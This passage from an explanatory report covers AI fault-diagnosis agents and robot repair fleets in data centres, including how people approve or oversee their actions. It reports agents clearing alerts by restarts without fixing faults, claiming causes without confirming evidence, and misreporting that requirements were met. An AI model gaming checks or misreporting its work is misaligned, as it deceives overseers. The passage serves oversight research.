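The SREGym scores in the table come from runs without background disturbances. When Clark and colleagues added some, such as programs that crashed and recovered by themselves, the best diagnosis score fell from 72.6% to 62.6%. All the agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure they were looking for. In several cases an agent found evidence of the real cause and dismissed it because it was unrelated to the disturbance.

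Unfamiliar faults were harder still. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, both diagnosed and fixed 60.8% of the problems from the older benchmarks but only 28.2% of 13 problems of new kinds. Its score on those 13 rose to 48.7% when disturbances were added, which suggests the sample is too small for a precise figure. In one of the new problems, which is close to what a repair hall faces, the researchers made a disk return occasional read errors. Two agents investigated it three times each. In all six runs, the agents blamed the application's error handling and did not propose checking the disk.

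Wang and colleagues also examined how the agents reached their answers. In about 30% of cases, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all the evidence needed to confirm it. Those answers count as correct, but someone who must approve a repair can't tell them from lucky guesses. The researchers dropped 46 of their 800 planned faults because these didn't produce stable or diagnosable symptoms. That is sensible for a repeatable benchmark, but it leaves out faults with unstable symptoms, such as a flapping link.

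Every case in these four benchmarks starts with a system that has failed, so the scores are little help in estimating how often an AI system would report a fault in a healthy machine. That rate matters because nearly all the machines in a data hall are healthy.

### Why most fault reports can be false

Three measures describe a diagnosing system's errors. Sensitivity is the share of faulty machines that it reports. Specificity is the share of healthy machines that it does not report. Precision is the share of its fault reports that are correct.

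The invented hall has 50,000 links, of which 100 are faulty on a given day. Suppose its diagnosing system has 95% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, figures that are also invented. Then each day brings:

- 95 true reports (95% of 100 faulty links)
- about 250 false reports (0.5% of 49,900 healthy links)
- a precision of about 28% (95 out of 345)

More than seven in ten reports are false, even though the system classifies about 99.5% of all links correctly, a figure its supplier could truthfully advertise. If robots acted on every report, they would work on about 250 healthy links a day.

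In general, if p is the share of machines that are faulty:

precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

In the hall p is only 0.002, so precision depends mainly on how often the system reports faults in healthy links. Raising sensitivity to 100% would lift precision only to about 29%. To reach 95% precision, the system would need a specificity of about 99.99%, which means five false reports a day instead of 250.

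Precision also depends heavily on how common faults are in the test. If a supplier tested the same system on a bench where half the links were broken, its precision would be 99.5%. An operator who reads that number in a brochure should ask what share of the tested links were faulty.

### A second test that can disagree

Now suppose the hall runs a second test on all 345 reported links, with an invented sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 98%. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, the second test confirms about 90 of the 95 real faults and only about 5 of the 250 false alarms. Precision rises from 28% to about 95%. But the hall now misses about 10 of its 100 faults, because the diagnosing system overlooks 5 and the second test wrongly clears another 5.

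That improvement depends on the errors being unrelated. If some of the false reports come from faulty error counters in the switches, a second program that reads the same counters gets the same wrong numbers and confirms those reports. The table shows how quickly this spoils the result in the invented hall.

| Share of false reports with a cause that also fools the second test | False reports left after the second test | Precision |
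|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 95% |
| 10% | 29 | 75% |
| 50% | 127 | 41% |
| All | 250 | 27% |

In the last row, the second test has made things slightly worse. It removes no false reports and still throws out five real faults.

Shared errors are especially dangerous when repairs escalate. If false reports were spread randomly across healthy links, only about one link a day would receive them two days in a row. But a link with a faulty counter could receive one daily and reach the end of Microsoft's repair sequence within days.

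Checks can fail together even when they don't share a sensor. In the AWS outage, a second health check over the same network would have failed just like the first. Two language models that read the same logs may also make the same mistake. The agents that Clark and colleagues tested ran on models from three companies, and all pursued the first plausible anomaly. Gopal and Krishnan cite a test of five models on OpenRCA in which the stronger models made the same main kinds of mistake as the weaker ones.

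A better second source measures something physically different, such as the error counter at the other end of the link or a photograph of the fibre's end. Operators can also measure how independent the two tests are. In the invented hall, the second test should confirm about 2% of the false reports if the tests are independent. If technicians find that it confirms 40%, the tests share a source of error.

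### Testing a fault by acting

Sometimes passive measurements can't separate the possible causes, and a machine has to do something to find out. Thierauf and Scheutz demonstrated this with a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. An object covered the depth camera on its head, so the navigation software detected obstacles wherever the robot turned. The robot narrowed down the fault like this:

1. Its wheels and motion sensor showed movement as commanded, but it was getting no closer to its destination.
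2. It held its gripper in front of the camera. The camera didn't detect the gripper, so either the camera or the arm could be at fault.
3. It moved the gripper in front of its laser scanner. The scanner registered the gripper, which showed that the arm worked.
4. The camera was therefore either broken or covered, and no available test could tell which. The robot had no remedy for a broken camera, so it swept its arm past the lens. That cleared the obstruction, and the robot finished its journey.

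The robot chooses its tests from a diagram that links each observation to the parts it depends on and the failures that could explain it. It prefers a test that involves about half of the remaining possible faults, because either result rules out many of them. With eight equally likely faults, three ideal tests would be enough to find the right one. The same idea could help with a flapping link. If a robot swaps in a transceiver known to work and the link keeps flapping, the old transceiver probably wasn't the problem.

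The evidence consists of demonstrations in four scenarios, without a measured success rate. Experts also had to supply the possible failures and the actions that resolve them. The researchers did not consider intermittent faults or tests that go wrong, although both would be common in a repair hall. If a faulty link happened to work during the test, this method would wrongly rule it out as the cause.

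Another demonstration shows how a failed repair can mislead. The researchers covered the laser scanner to imitate damage. The robot swept its arm past the scanner, found no improvement, concluded that the scanner was broken and carried on slowly without it. That was the intended diagnosis, but the robot would have reached the same conclusion if the scanner had been covered in dirt that the arm couldn't dislodge.

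### Restarting without knowing the cause

In some cases a fleet can act sensibly without a firm diagnosis. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 two-armed robots that learned to pack phones into boxes. A control program runs each robot, and management software called HotSwarm checks regularly that the program responds. A program that stops responding may have crashed or just be slow, and the two look the same from outside. Without determining which has happened, HotSwarm ends the program and starts a new one for the same robot. If the old program was only slow, the fleet loses at most one attempt at the task, typically about three minutes of work.

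Even this minor action needs a safeguard. An instruction computed for the old program might arrive after the restart and move the robot as though it were still in its earlier position. Each program therefore has its own identifier, and the new program discards any instruction addressed to the old one.

Because the programs that train the robots' shared AI model hold hours of accumulated work, HotSwarm treats them differently. They save their progress regularly and resume from the latest save. People still repair hardware and reset the workspace.

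During one working day, the fleet had 30 incidents on 22 robots and lost 1.3% of its operating time to them. Nine of the incidents began with hardware faults, and most of the rest with computing or network faults. In 23 of the incidents, the robot went back to work. Three others were still open when the run ended, and four robots whose computers ran out of memory within two minutes of each other didn't go back to work.

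This policy is reasonable because a mistaken restart does little harm, but restarting a switch on the same weak evidence could cut off 96 links. HotSwarm also sets no limit on restarts of a robot's control program. A repair hall would do better to count them, because a program that needs restarting every hour has a fault that restarting doesn't fix.

### A procedure for the repair hall

Before robots act on a new diagnosing system's reports, an operator can take these steps:

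1. Run the system without letting it act. It produces its reports while technicians keep working as before. In the invented hall this yields 345 reports a day, and technicians can inspect a random sample to estimate precision.
2. Compare the reports with known outcomes, including faults that the system missed. Random inspection won't find many of those. Only about 5 of the 49,655 unreported links are faulty, so a technician would have to check nearly 10,000 to find one. It is far easier to look at faults that came to light in other ways, such as user complaints, and to plant known faults on spare links. Planted faults tend to be clear-cut, so the comparison needs real intermittent ones as well.
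3. Require a second source before any physical work, and choose one that doesn't share the first source's sensors.
4. Start with the least invasive test that could change the decision. Reading the counters at both ends touches nothing. Reseating interrupts the link for a few seconds, so it comes later, even though it is the first repair.
5. Verify after the repair, with a check that runs long enough to catch the original fault.

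The operator should repeat the trial after the switches, software or AI model change, because Gopal and Krishnan's results suggest that a system can lose most of its accuracy when its rules no longer fit.

The last step, testing the link after a repair, has to run long enough to catch an intermittent fault. Suppose a link in the invented hall drops data at random moments, on average once every six hours. After a useless repair, a one-minute test would still pass more than 99% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching the fault, the software would have to watch the link for about 18 hours. A full day is safer still, because temperature can affect dirty connectors. The check should also cover neighbouring links. Hong and colleagues suggest matching repair actions against later failures, which would show whether the robot had disturbed nearby cables.

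### Why a successful repair doesn't prove the diagnosis

If a link works after a reseat, the diagnosis may still be wrong. The reboot or the better electrical contact may have fixed the link, or it may have recovered by itself, and success doesn't show which.

Clark and colleagues found that, depending on the agent, 22% to 62% of runs with a wrong initial diagnosis still ended in a working fix. Sometimes the agent recognised a familiar symptom and applied a standard remedy without understanding the cause. In other runs it noticed that the failure persisted, reconsidered and tried something else. One agent needed an average of 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. An extra attempt may be harmless in software, but in a data hall it could mean another needless physical repair.

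A restart can also clear the alert and leave the fault in place. Clark and colleagues point out that a simple loop of restarts "solves" 8 of 18 repair problems in ITBench this way, so they check the running system instead of its alerts.

False diagnoses can even raise the success rate in a repair log. Suppose the invented hall's system reports 95 faulty links and 250 healthy ones each day, and reseating fixes 60 of the faulty links. The healthy links also pass their test afterwards, so the log shows about 310 successes in 345 repairs, or 90%. Without the false reports, the same robots would have a success rate of 63%.

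Operators can measure more accurately how often reseating fixes a link by delaying the reseat on a random selection of reported links that carry unimportant traffic. If the delayed links recover nearly as often as the reseated ones, most of the apparent successes would have happened without the robots.

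## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Even with a second test, the robots in the hypothetical hall would work on about five healthy links a day. Whether a person should approve a job first depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so a single level of oversight for the whole fleet would either slow reseats too much or check work on switches too little.

### Automating diagnosis, decision and action separately

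Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a model for choosing what to automate and how far. They divided the work into four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A system can automate each to a different degree. In the invented hall, the four functions are reading the error counters, concluding that a link is faulty, choosing to reseat its transceiver and moving the gripper. Checking the link afterwards means acquiring and analysing information again.

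Most data centres already automate much of the work of acquiring and analysing information, while technicians do the repairs. In Meta's trials, by contrast, a person decides to restart the computer and a mechanical finger presses the button. Prior approval involves a person in choosing the action, so it can be used even when the diagnosis is fully automatic and a robot carries out the action.

An operator who distrusts the diagnosis may need to involve a person earlier, when the fault is diagnosed. A supervisor who sees only the conclusion "switch 12 is faulty" and approves the replacement is accepting an analysis that nobody has checked. To check it, the supervisor would also need the counter readings. Alternatively, a technician could make the diagnosis and leave only the physical work to the robot.

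Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to look first at how automation affects people's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skills, and then at its reliability and the consequences of mistakes. The calculation later in this section mostly uses reliability and consequences because they are easier to put into numbers. It treats the reviewer's catch rate (the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer refuses) as fixed, although a badly designed approval job can lower it.

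### Five tests for each action

One test for whether an action needs approval is whether the fleet can undo it. A robot that pulls out a transceiver can put it back seconds later. Restarting a server wipes whatever it held in memory. A healthy switch that has been removed can go back into the rack if nobody has erased or scrapped it, but its links stay down in the meantime. Deleting the only copy of a customer's data can't be undone. Operators should test a method for undoing an action before relying on it. In the AWS outage of October 2025, the feature meant to let engineers return to an earlier plan stopped the automation from repairing the damage.

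**What is its reach?** An action's reach is how many machines, services or people it can affect if it is wrong. Small actions can add up to a large one. Hong and colleagues suggest that if reseating has fixed several links on a switch, the robots could reseat every transceiver on it as a precaution. That might well prevent faults, but it could mean 96 interruptions, most of them on links that nobody has reported as faulty. A supervisor should see such a batch as one proposal, with its combined reach. Reach also changes with circumstances. Removing one of two switches that back each other up may do little harm, unless the other is already down.

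**Is anyone physically near?** Hong and colleagues call safety "a major concern" where people and robots share a space, and in 2024 they were still experimenting with how robots should move around a hall. They also note that racks can be very tall and that even a skilled technician finds it hard to remove heavy hardware at head height or above. A robot that drops a switch from that height could seriously injure someone, and a supervisor in another building may not know that a technician is kneeling behind the rack.

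Whether an action should wait for approval depends partly on how fast harm grows in the meantime. A flapping network link that slows some requests can usually wait an hour, but an overheating battery can't. When harm grows faster than a supervisor can answer, it often helps to have the fleet isolate the machine immediately, since that can be reversed, and a person approve the replacement later. This works only if enough healthy capacity remains. AWS's health checks, for example, did their damage by taking working machines out of service.

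The operator needs to know the precision of the diagnosis for each kind of repair, which comes from the trials and technicians' inspections described earlier. An average over all repairs can hide very low precision for the most drastic one. A proposal also counts as wrong here if the fault is real but the repair is the wrong one, such as having a robot replace a switch when the problem is dirt on a fibre.

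These tests can give different results for the same repair at different times. Replacing a switch at night, with its traffic already moved elsewhere and nobody in the hall, is much less risky than replacing it at noon. The software should therefore apply the tests each time a robot is about to act, using current information, and not just once when the operator buys the fleet.

### When approval pays for itself

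Suppose the diagnosing system proposes a repair. The chance that the proposal is wrong is 1 − precision. If it is wrong, the reviewer refuses it with a probability equal to the catch rate, and the hall avoids the cost of the wrong repair. Multiplying these gives the average saving per review. The hall pays for the review every time, whether or not the proposal is wrong. Approval therefore pays when:

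(1 − precision) × catch rate × cost of a wrong action > cost of review and delay

Irreversible actions and actions with a long reach raise the cost of a wrong action. Fast-growing harm raises the cost of delay.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* provides a precedent for this method with an expected-value criterion for choosing whether a person or automation should detect failures. The criterion uses how often each one misses failures and raises false alarms, the losses from wrong decisions and the gains from right ones, and how common failures are. Under the approval rule, by contrast, the person checks the automation instead of replacing it.

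This example assumes that review in the invented hall has a catch rate of 60% and costs $10 per proposal, which covers the reviewer's time and the extra minutes that the link stays faulty. The next section discusses how to measure a catch rate. The costs of wrong repairs below are also invented. Precision is 94.8% with the second test and 27.5% without it.

| Repair | Cost if wrong | Average saving per review at 94.8% precision | Average saving per review at 27.5% precision | Error rate at which review breaks even |
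|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseat a transceiver | $50 | $1.56 | $21.75 | 33% |
| Clean a transceiver and fibre | $200 | $6.24 | $87 | 8.3% |
| Replace a cable | $2,000 | $62.40 | $870 | 0.83% |
| Replace a switch | $20,000 | $624 | $8,700 | 0.083% |

With the second test, a $10 review saves $1.56 on a reseat and $624 on a switch, so only the switch is worth reviewing. Approval is worthwhile when a wrong repair would cost more than about $320. Without the second test, that threshold drops to about $23, and even reseating needs approval. Better diagnosis is therefore one way to free reviewers from small jobs.

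The switch figure assumes that 94.8% of switch proposals are correct, which is probably too high. A robot replaces a switch only after the three milder repairs have failed. Suppose 90 real faults enter the repair sequence each day, and each of those three repairs fixes 80% of the faults that reach it. Then only 0.72 faults a day would reach the switch replacement step. Suppose one healthy link a day also reaches that step because a broken error counter makes both tests give the wrong result. Out of every 172 proposals to replace a switch, 100 would be wrong. The diagnosing system's overall precision would still look excellent, because most of its reports lead to reseats.

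Delay can also change the answer. If a broken link idles part of an AI cluster, costing $600 an hour, and the supervisor takes an hour to respond, the wait uses up nearly all of the $624, so a faster reviewer is worth paying for. How long requests wait depends mainly on staffing, which a later section covers.

Monitoring with a veto suits some of the cases in between. It costs less than prior approval because nobody waits, but the supervisor has less time and catches fewer mistakes. If a veto stops 20% of wrong cleanings and costs $1 per job in attention, it saves $2.08 at 94.8% precision. Prior approval for the same cleaning would cost $3.76 more than it saved.

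### Good repairs that a reviewer refuses

Reviewers also refuse repairs that the hall needs. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields, warn that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. The cost of wrong refusals belongs on the right-hand side of the rule:

(1 − precision) × catch rate × cost of a wrong action > cost of review and delay + precision × share of correct proposals refused × cost of refusing a needed repair

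Suppose the reviewer in the invented hall refuses 5% of correct proposals, and each wrong refusal costs $200 because the link stays faulty until the system reports it again. At 94.8% precision, this adds $9.48 to the cost of each review. Approval for switches is still clearly worthwhile. For reseating at 27.5% precision, wrong refusals add $2.75, so the net gain per review falls from $11.75 to $9. Approval for reseating would stop saving money at that precision if the reviewer refused about one in five correct proposals.

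Wrong refusals matter more as the diagnosing system improves. If 99.9% of 10,000 proposals were correct, a reviewer who refused 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones would refuse 6 wrong proposals and about 500 correct ones, so about 99% of the refusals would be mistakes. The reviewer could do less harm by sending a doubtful proposal back for another test, which might take minutes, than by refusing it, which might leave the link faulty for a day.

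### Where money is the wrong measure

The rule works for losses that an operator can absorb many times over, such as interrupted links. It shouldn't be used to decide how much risk of injury a technician has to accept. If the chance of an injury is small enough, the review will always look too expensive, even though the operator saves the $10 by skipping it and the technician suffers any injury.

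Where a robot could injure someone, the operator should first require that nobody be within its reach while it moves. Prior approval alone can't guarantee this, because a reviewer with a 60% catch rate misses four wrong proposals in ten, and a remote reviewer may not see the technician. Protection has to come mainly from devices that detect people or keep them out, with approval as an extra check. A later section discusses these devices.

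A wrong replacement could also endanger people outside the hall if the switch carries emergency calls or a hospital's records. Refusing or delaying a needed repair could endanger the same people, so requiring prior approval isn't automatically safer. The operator needs to know which services depend on the switch and keep a second route working before the robot or the reviewer acts.

Average loss is also a poor guide when one mistake could be ruinous. An expected loss of $500 might mean losing $500 every time or losing $5 million once in 10,000 actions. A large cloud company could treat these alike, but a $5 million loss could close a small one. Destroying the only copy of someone's data is similar, since compensation doesn't bring the data back. Such actions should need approval even when their average loss is small.

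### Dropping approval and bringing it back

Reviewing switch replacements costs more than it saves when the error rate is below $10 ÷ (0.6 × $20,000), or about 0.083%, which is one wrong proposal in 1,200. Showing that a system has an error rate this low takes a lot of evidence.

The rule of three is a statistical shortcut for estimating an upper limit on the error rate from a run of correct proposals. If the true error rate is e, the chance of n correct proposals in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when n reaches 3/e. So if the first n proposals are all correct, the operator can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. To be that confident that the error rate is below 0.083%, the operator needs about 3,600 correct proposals in a row.

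If the invented hall gets one switch proposal a day, collecting 3,600 correct ones would take almost ten years. By then the operator would surely have changed the switches, the software and the AI model, so the early results would be weak evidence about the current system. In practice, then, switch replacements in this hall still need approval. Ten identical halls could pool their results and finish in a year, although Gopal and Krishnan's results suggest caution in assuming that two installations are alike. Cable replacement needs about 360 correct proposals and cleaning about 36.

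Counting has a few traps:

- A proposal counts as correct only if an inspection confirms it. A supervisor's approval doesn't show that the switch was broken, and neither does a link that works afterwards.
- An operator can't start again from zero after each mistake and wait for a clean run. Even a poor system will eventually produce one. With one mistake in the record, the total needed for the switch case rises from 3,600 to about 5,700.
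- The proposals must resemble the ones that will come later. A run of obviously dead switches is weak evidence about switches that fail intermittently.

Wrong refusals somewhat reduce the evidence needed to justify dropping approval. If the reviewer refuses 5% of correct proposals and each wrong refusal costs $200, approval costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 0.17%. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 1,800 correct proposals. But it would be odd to drop approval because of the reviewer's mistakes without first trying to improve the review.

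Reducing the cost of a mistake is often easier than proving that mistakes are extremely rare. Suppose the hall moves traffic off a switch before the robot touches it, checks that a spare is ready and keeps the old switch until the new one has passed its tests. If these steps cut the cost of a wrong replacement from $20,000 to $500, the break-even error rate rises to 3.3%, and about 90 correct proposals would be enough evidence that errors are below that rate. The current error rate of 5.2% would still be too high, but 3.3% is a realistic target.

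Operators can phase out approval requirements gradually. They can first move the fleet to monitoring with veto, while a person keeps reviewing a random one in ten proposals before the robots act. Those reviews let operators keep measuring the error rate after most of the human checks have stopped.

Several events should bring approval back:

- An inspection finds a wrong action of a kind that was supposed to be almost error-free. At the break-even rate for switches, the chance of even one mistake in the next 100 replacements is only about 8%, so an early mistake suggests that the operator's estimate was too optimistic.
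- Someone changes the AI model, the monitoring software or the type of switch.
- Proposals suddenly multiply. If the hall's robots normally get 95 jobs a day and now have 300, one shared cause is more likely than 200 new broken links.
- Repairs stop holding, or the two tests start to disagree much more often than before.
- Spare capacity runs low, so that a mistake would cost more than the operator assumed.

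Software should automatically restore the approval requirement when one of these happens, and only a person should be able to remove it again. Because this can suddenly overwhelm a supervisor with requests, the fleet also needs a plan for work that nobody has time to review. The plan is usually to leave the machine as it is, if that is safe.

### Should a person approve everything?

There is a good case for requiring approval of every action when a fleet is new. Reviewing every proposal helps people learn how often each type of proposed repair is correct and how much harm a mistake does. A blanket rule also avoids mistakes in sorting actions into harmless and dangerous ones. Before the October 2025 outage, AWS's engineers could easily have classed "delete very old plans" as harmless. The rule is also easy to audit, because any action without a logged approval is a breach.

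Once the fleet settles down, requiring approval for every reseat can cost more than it saves. If all 95 daily proposals in the invented hall were reseats at 94.8% precision, reviewing them would cost $950 a day and save about $148. The effect on the reviewer could be worse, because reviewing many harmless jobs can weaken the check on a dangerous one. Someone who reads dozens of correct reseat proposals may well approve the one bad switch replacement among them. If the extra volume cut the catch rate from 60% to 20%, each switch review would save $208 instead of $624.

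Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting AI outputs quickly. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a reviewer who approves everything adds nothing, even if every approval is documented. They also warn of an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it. They think real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems of several interacting AI agents.

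Other layers of oversight can supplement approval. In one, called systemic oversight, people look at results over days or weeks and then retrain, redesign or restrict the system. In the repair hall, an engineer might never approve a single reseat but notice that reseats on one row of racks hardly ever last, and stop them there. Systemic oversight can't undo an action already taken, so it is a poor substitute for approval on switches, though a reasonable one on reseats.

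It is better to require approval for every action until the system has been measured, and then drop the requirement for reseating and probably for cleaning. Reviewers can use the time this saves to review actions on cables and switches.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Some operators will also have legal duties. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Providers can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

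As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

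Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, is the only use for which Article 14 requires people to confirm the output before anyone acts on it. At least two competent people must separately verify a match, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The operator of a repair fleet that counts as high-risk would still have to work out which repairs need approval.

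Many repair fleets may not count as high-risk under the Act. One route into the high-risk class is Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure. In examples from draft guidelines on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, but systems that manage trouble tickets or predict network load are not. McCann FitzGerald, a law firm, calls this route "a narrow gateway" in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

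A system that only opens repair orders for flapping links looks a lot like ticket management. But the Commission's reasons for leaving out some other systems fit a repair fleet less well. It leaves out a system that warns of power-grid failures partly because the system doesn't act by itself, so a false warning causes no outage. It leaves out patrol robots in heating plants because they can only detect problems and can't intervene. A diagnostic system that sends out robots does intervene, and a false report from it can cause an outage. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that the ticket example covers such a system.

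The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and changed the definition of a safety component. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the term covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, and components whose failure endangers them. Systems that serve only purposes such as efficiency, automation or convenience don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Software that reseats transceivers in an empty hall is therefore probably not a safety component, but software that moves a heavy arm next to technicians might be.

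The other route into the high-risk class is through product law, where the amendments changed the rules for robots. They moved machinery to Section B of the Act's Annex I, where Article 14 doesn't apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the EU's machinery regulation that reflect the Act's high-risk rules, including those on oversight. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028, but robot makers won't know the exact wording until the Commission adopts them.

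Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under product law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators rushed the amendments through before the original Annex III date of 2 August 2026. A high-risk system already in use before its date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A repair fleet from 2026 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years if it isn't significantly redesigned.

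## Helping people catch the system's mistakes, and measuring whether they do

The calculations for the invented hall assumed that a reviewer refuses 60% of wrong repairs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which people did far worse. The company hired 1,053 paid testers to work with its coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured, and only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. If reviewers in the hall refused wrong repairs at that rate, reviewing a switch replacement would save about $141 instead of $624.

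People might do better in their own jobs, since the testers had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check. But a false diagnosis could be even harder to catch than a dangerous command, which anyone can recognize by reading it properly. An order to replace a healthy switch looks just like an order to replace a broken one.

### Why a reviewer approves a wrong action

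Habit partly explains why people approve dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Each session contained one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different sessions, not from following one person over time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying attention.

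In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so the 97% doesn't prove that people are careless. Responses to the planted command are better evidence, since everyone should have refused it.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same habit in public software projects. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.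 But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it. Yu and colleagues can't rule this out because they had no direct measure of the code's quality.

Reviewers may also rely too much on the system, accepting its output because it looks finished and nothing has visibly failed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent. Each person received some correct code, some code with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and some code with a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants easily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some found evidence of the defect but misread it. A repair hall has silent defects too, such as a network link that keeps dropping and reconnecting but happens to pass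 a one-minute test.

Knowing about security or privacy problems with coding agents doesn't seem to make developers check the agents' actions more closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of such a problem, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users might both hear of more incidents and approve more freely. Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't much more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The developers reported their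 own behaviour, and may have described it as more careful than it was.

Some reviewers lack the context to judge an agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing only its output, so they need to supervise it while it works. However, one person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues scrolled through YouTube while the agent was working. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review. They suggest that inspecting the changes gives people something concrete to check, although careful people may simply be more likely both to inspect changes and to review risky actions closely.

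Pressure to keep work moving makes all this worse. The interviewee who watched YouTube told Dissanayake and colleagues, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless." In the data that Yu and colleagues studied, the typical time from submission to review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may reflect a growing backlog. People also turn off the requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks switched off. None of this isolates the effect of pressure, but a supervisor who knows that a broken link is idling an expensive AI cluster has an obvious reason to approve quickly. A repair hall shouldn't let supervisors set their own screens to "always approve".

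### What better displays did and didn't improve

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested whether a better display helps people find an agent's errors. They used Magentic-UI, a system in which an AI agent carries out tasks in a web browser, and ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and saw Magentic-UI's usual display, with the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The agent's most common mistake, in six cases, was to estimate a child's ticket price it couldn't find. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Participants found the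 record long and repetitive, and several checked little beyond the final result.

The second study compared three shorter displays. Participants judged whether the answer to each finished task was correct, with the full record still available.

| Display | What it emphasised | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
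| Citation | A written justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, plus the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The checklist did best but took longest. Each figure for wrong answers rests on only 23 judgements, and each display came with different tasks, so the differences could partly reflect task difficulty or chance. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible series of steps but not how badly the agent carried out one of them.

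For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement, and clicking the symbol led to the supporting text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the usual one, and half the answers were wrong.

- People who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, down from 271 (an effect size of −0.65).
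- Overall accuracy barely changed, from 72.9% to 77.1% (an effect size of 0.18). That is two more correct judgements out of 48.
- When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6 (an effect size of 0.85).

With so few participants, the time saving could be chance, and the increase in confidence is only just statistically significant. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with both displays. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting good answers that people had refused with the usual display. In a repair hall, such a display might therefore reduce needless refusals without stopping any more wrong repairs.

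The researchers prepared the new display by hand from the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. This may help to explain the misplaced confidence. Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the displays. A supervisor can't redo a switch diagnosis so easily, so the display could help or mislead people more in a data hall.

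### Finding the weak point in a review

The framework by Gaube and colleagues can help an operator find out why reviews fail. In the framework, the overseer monitors the AI system, assesses the risk, decides whether to act, intervenes, and then watches what happens. Monitoring works only if the right information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervening depends on whether the overseer is able to act and a suitable action is possible at that moment.

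Suppose a supervisor in the invented hall approves the replacement of a healthy switch. If the screen left out a reading that contradicted the diagnosis, the operator needs a better screen. If the reading was there but the supervisor misunderstood it, training would help more. If the supervisor recognised the mistake but the robot had already unplugged the switch, the operator needs to let supervisors intervene earlier.

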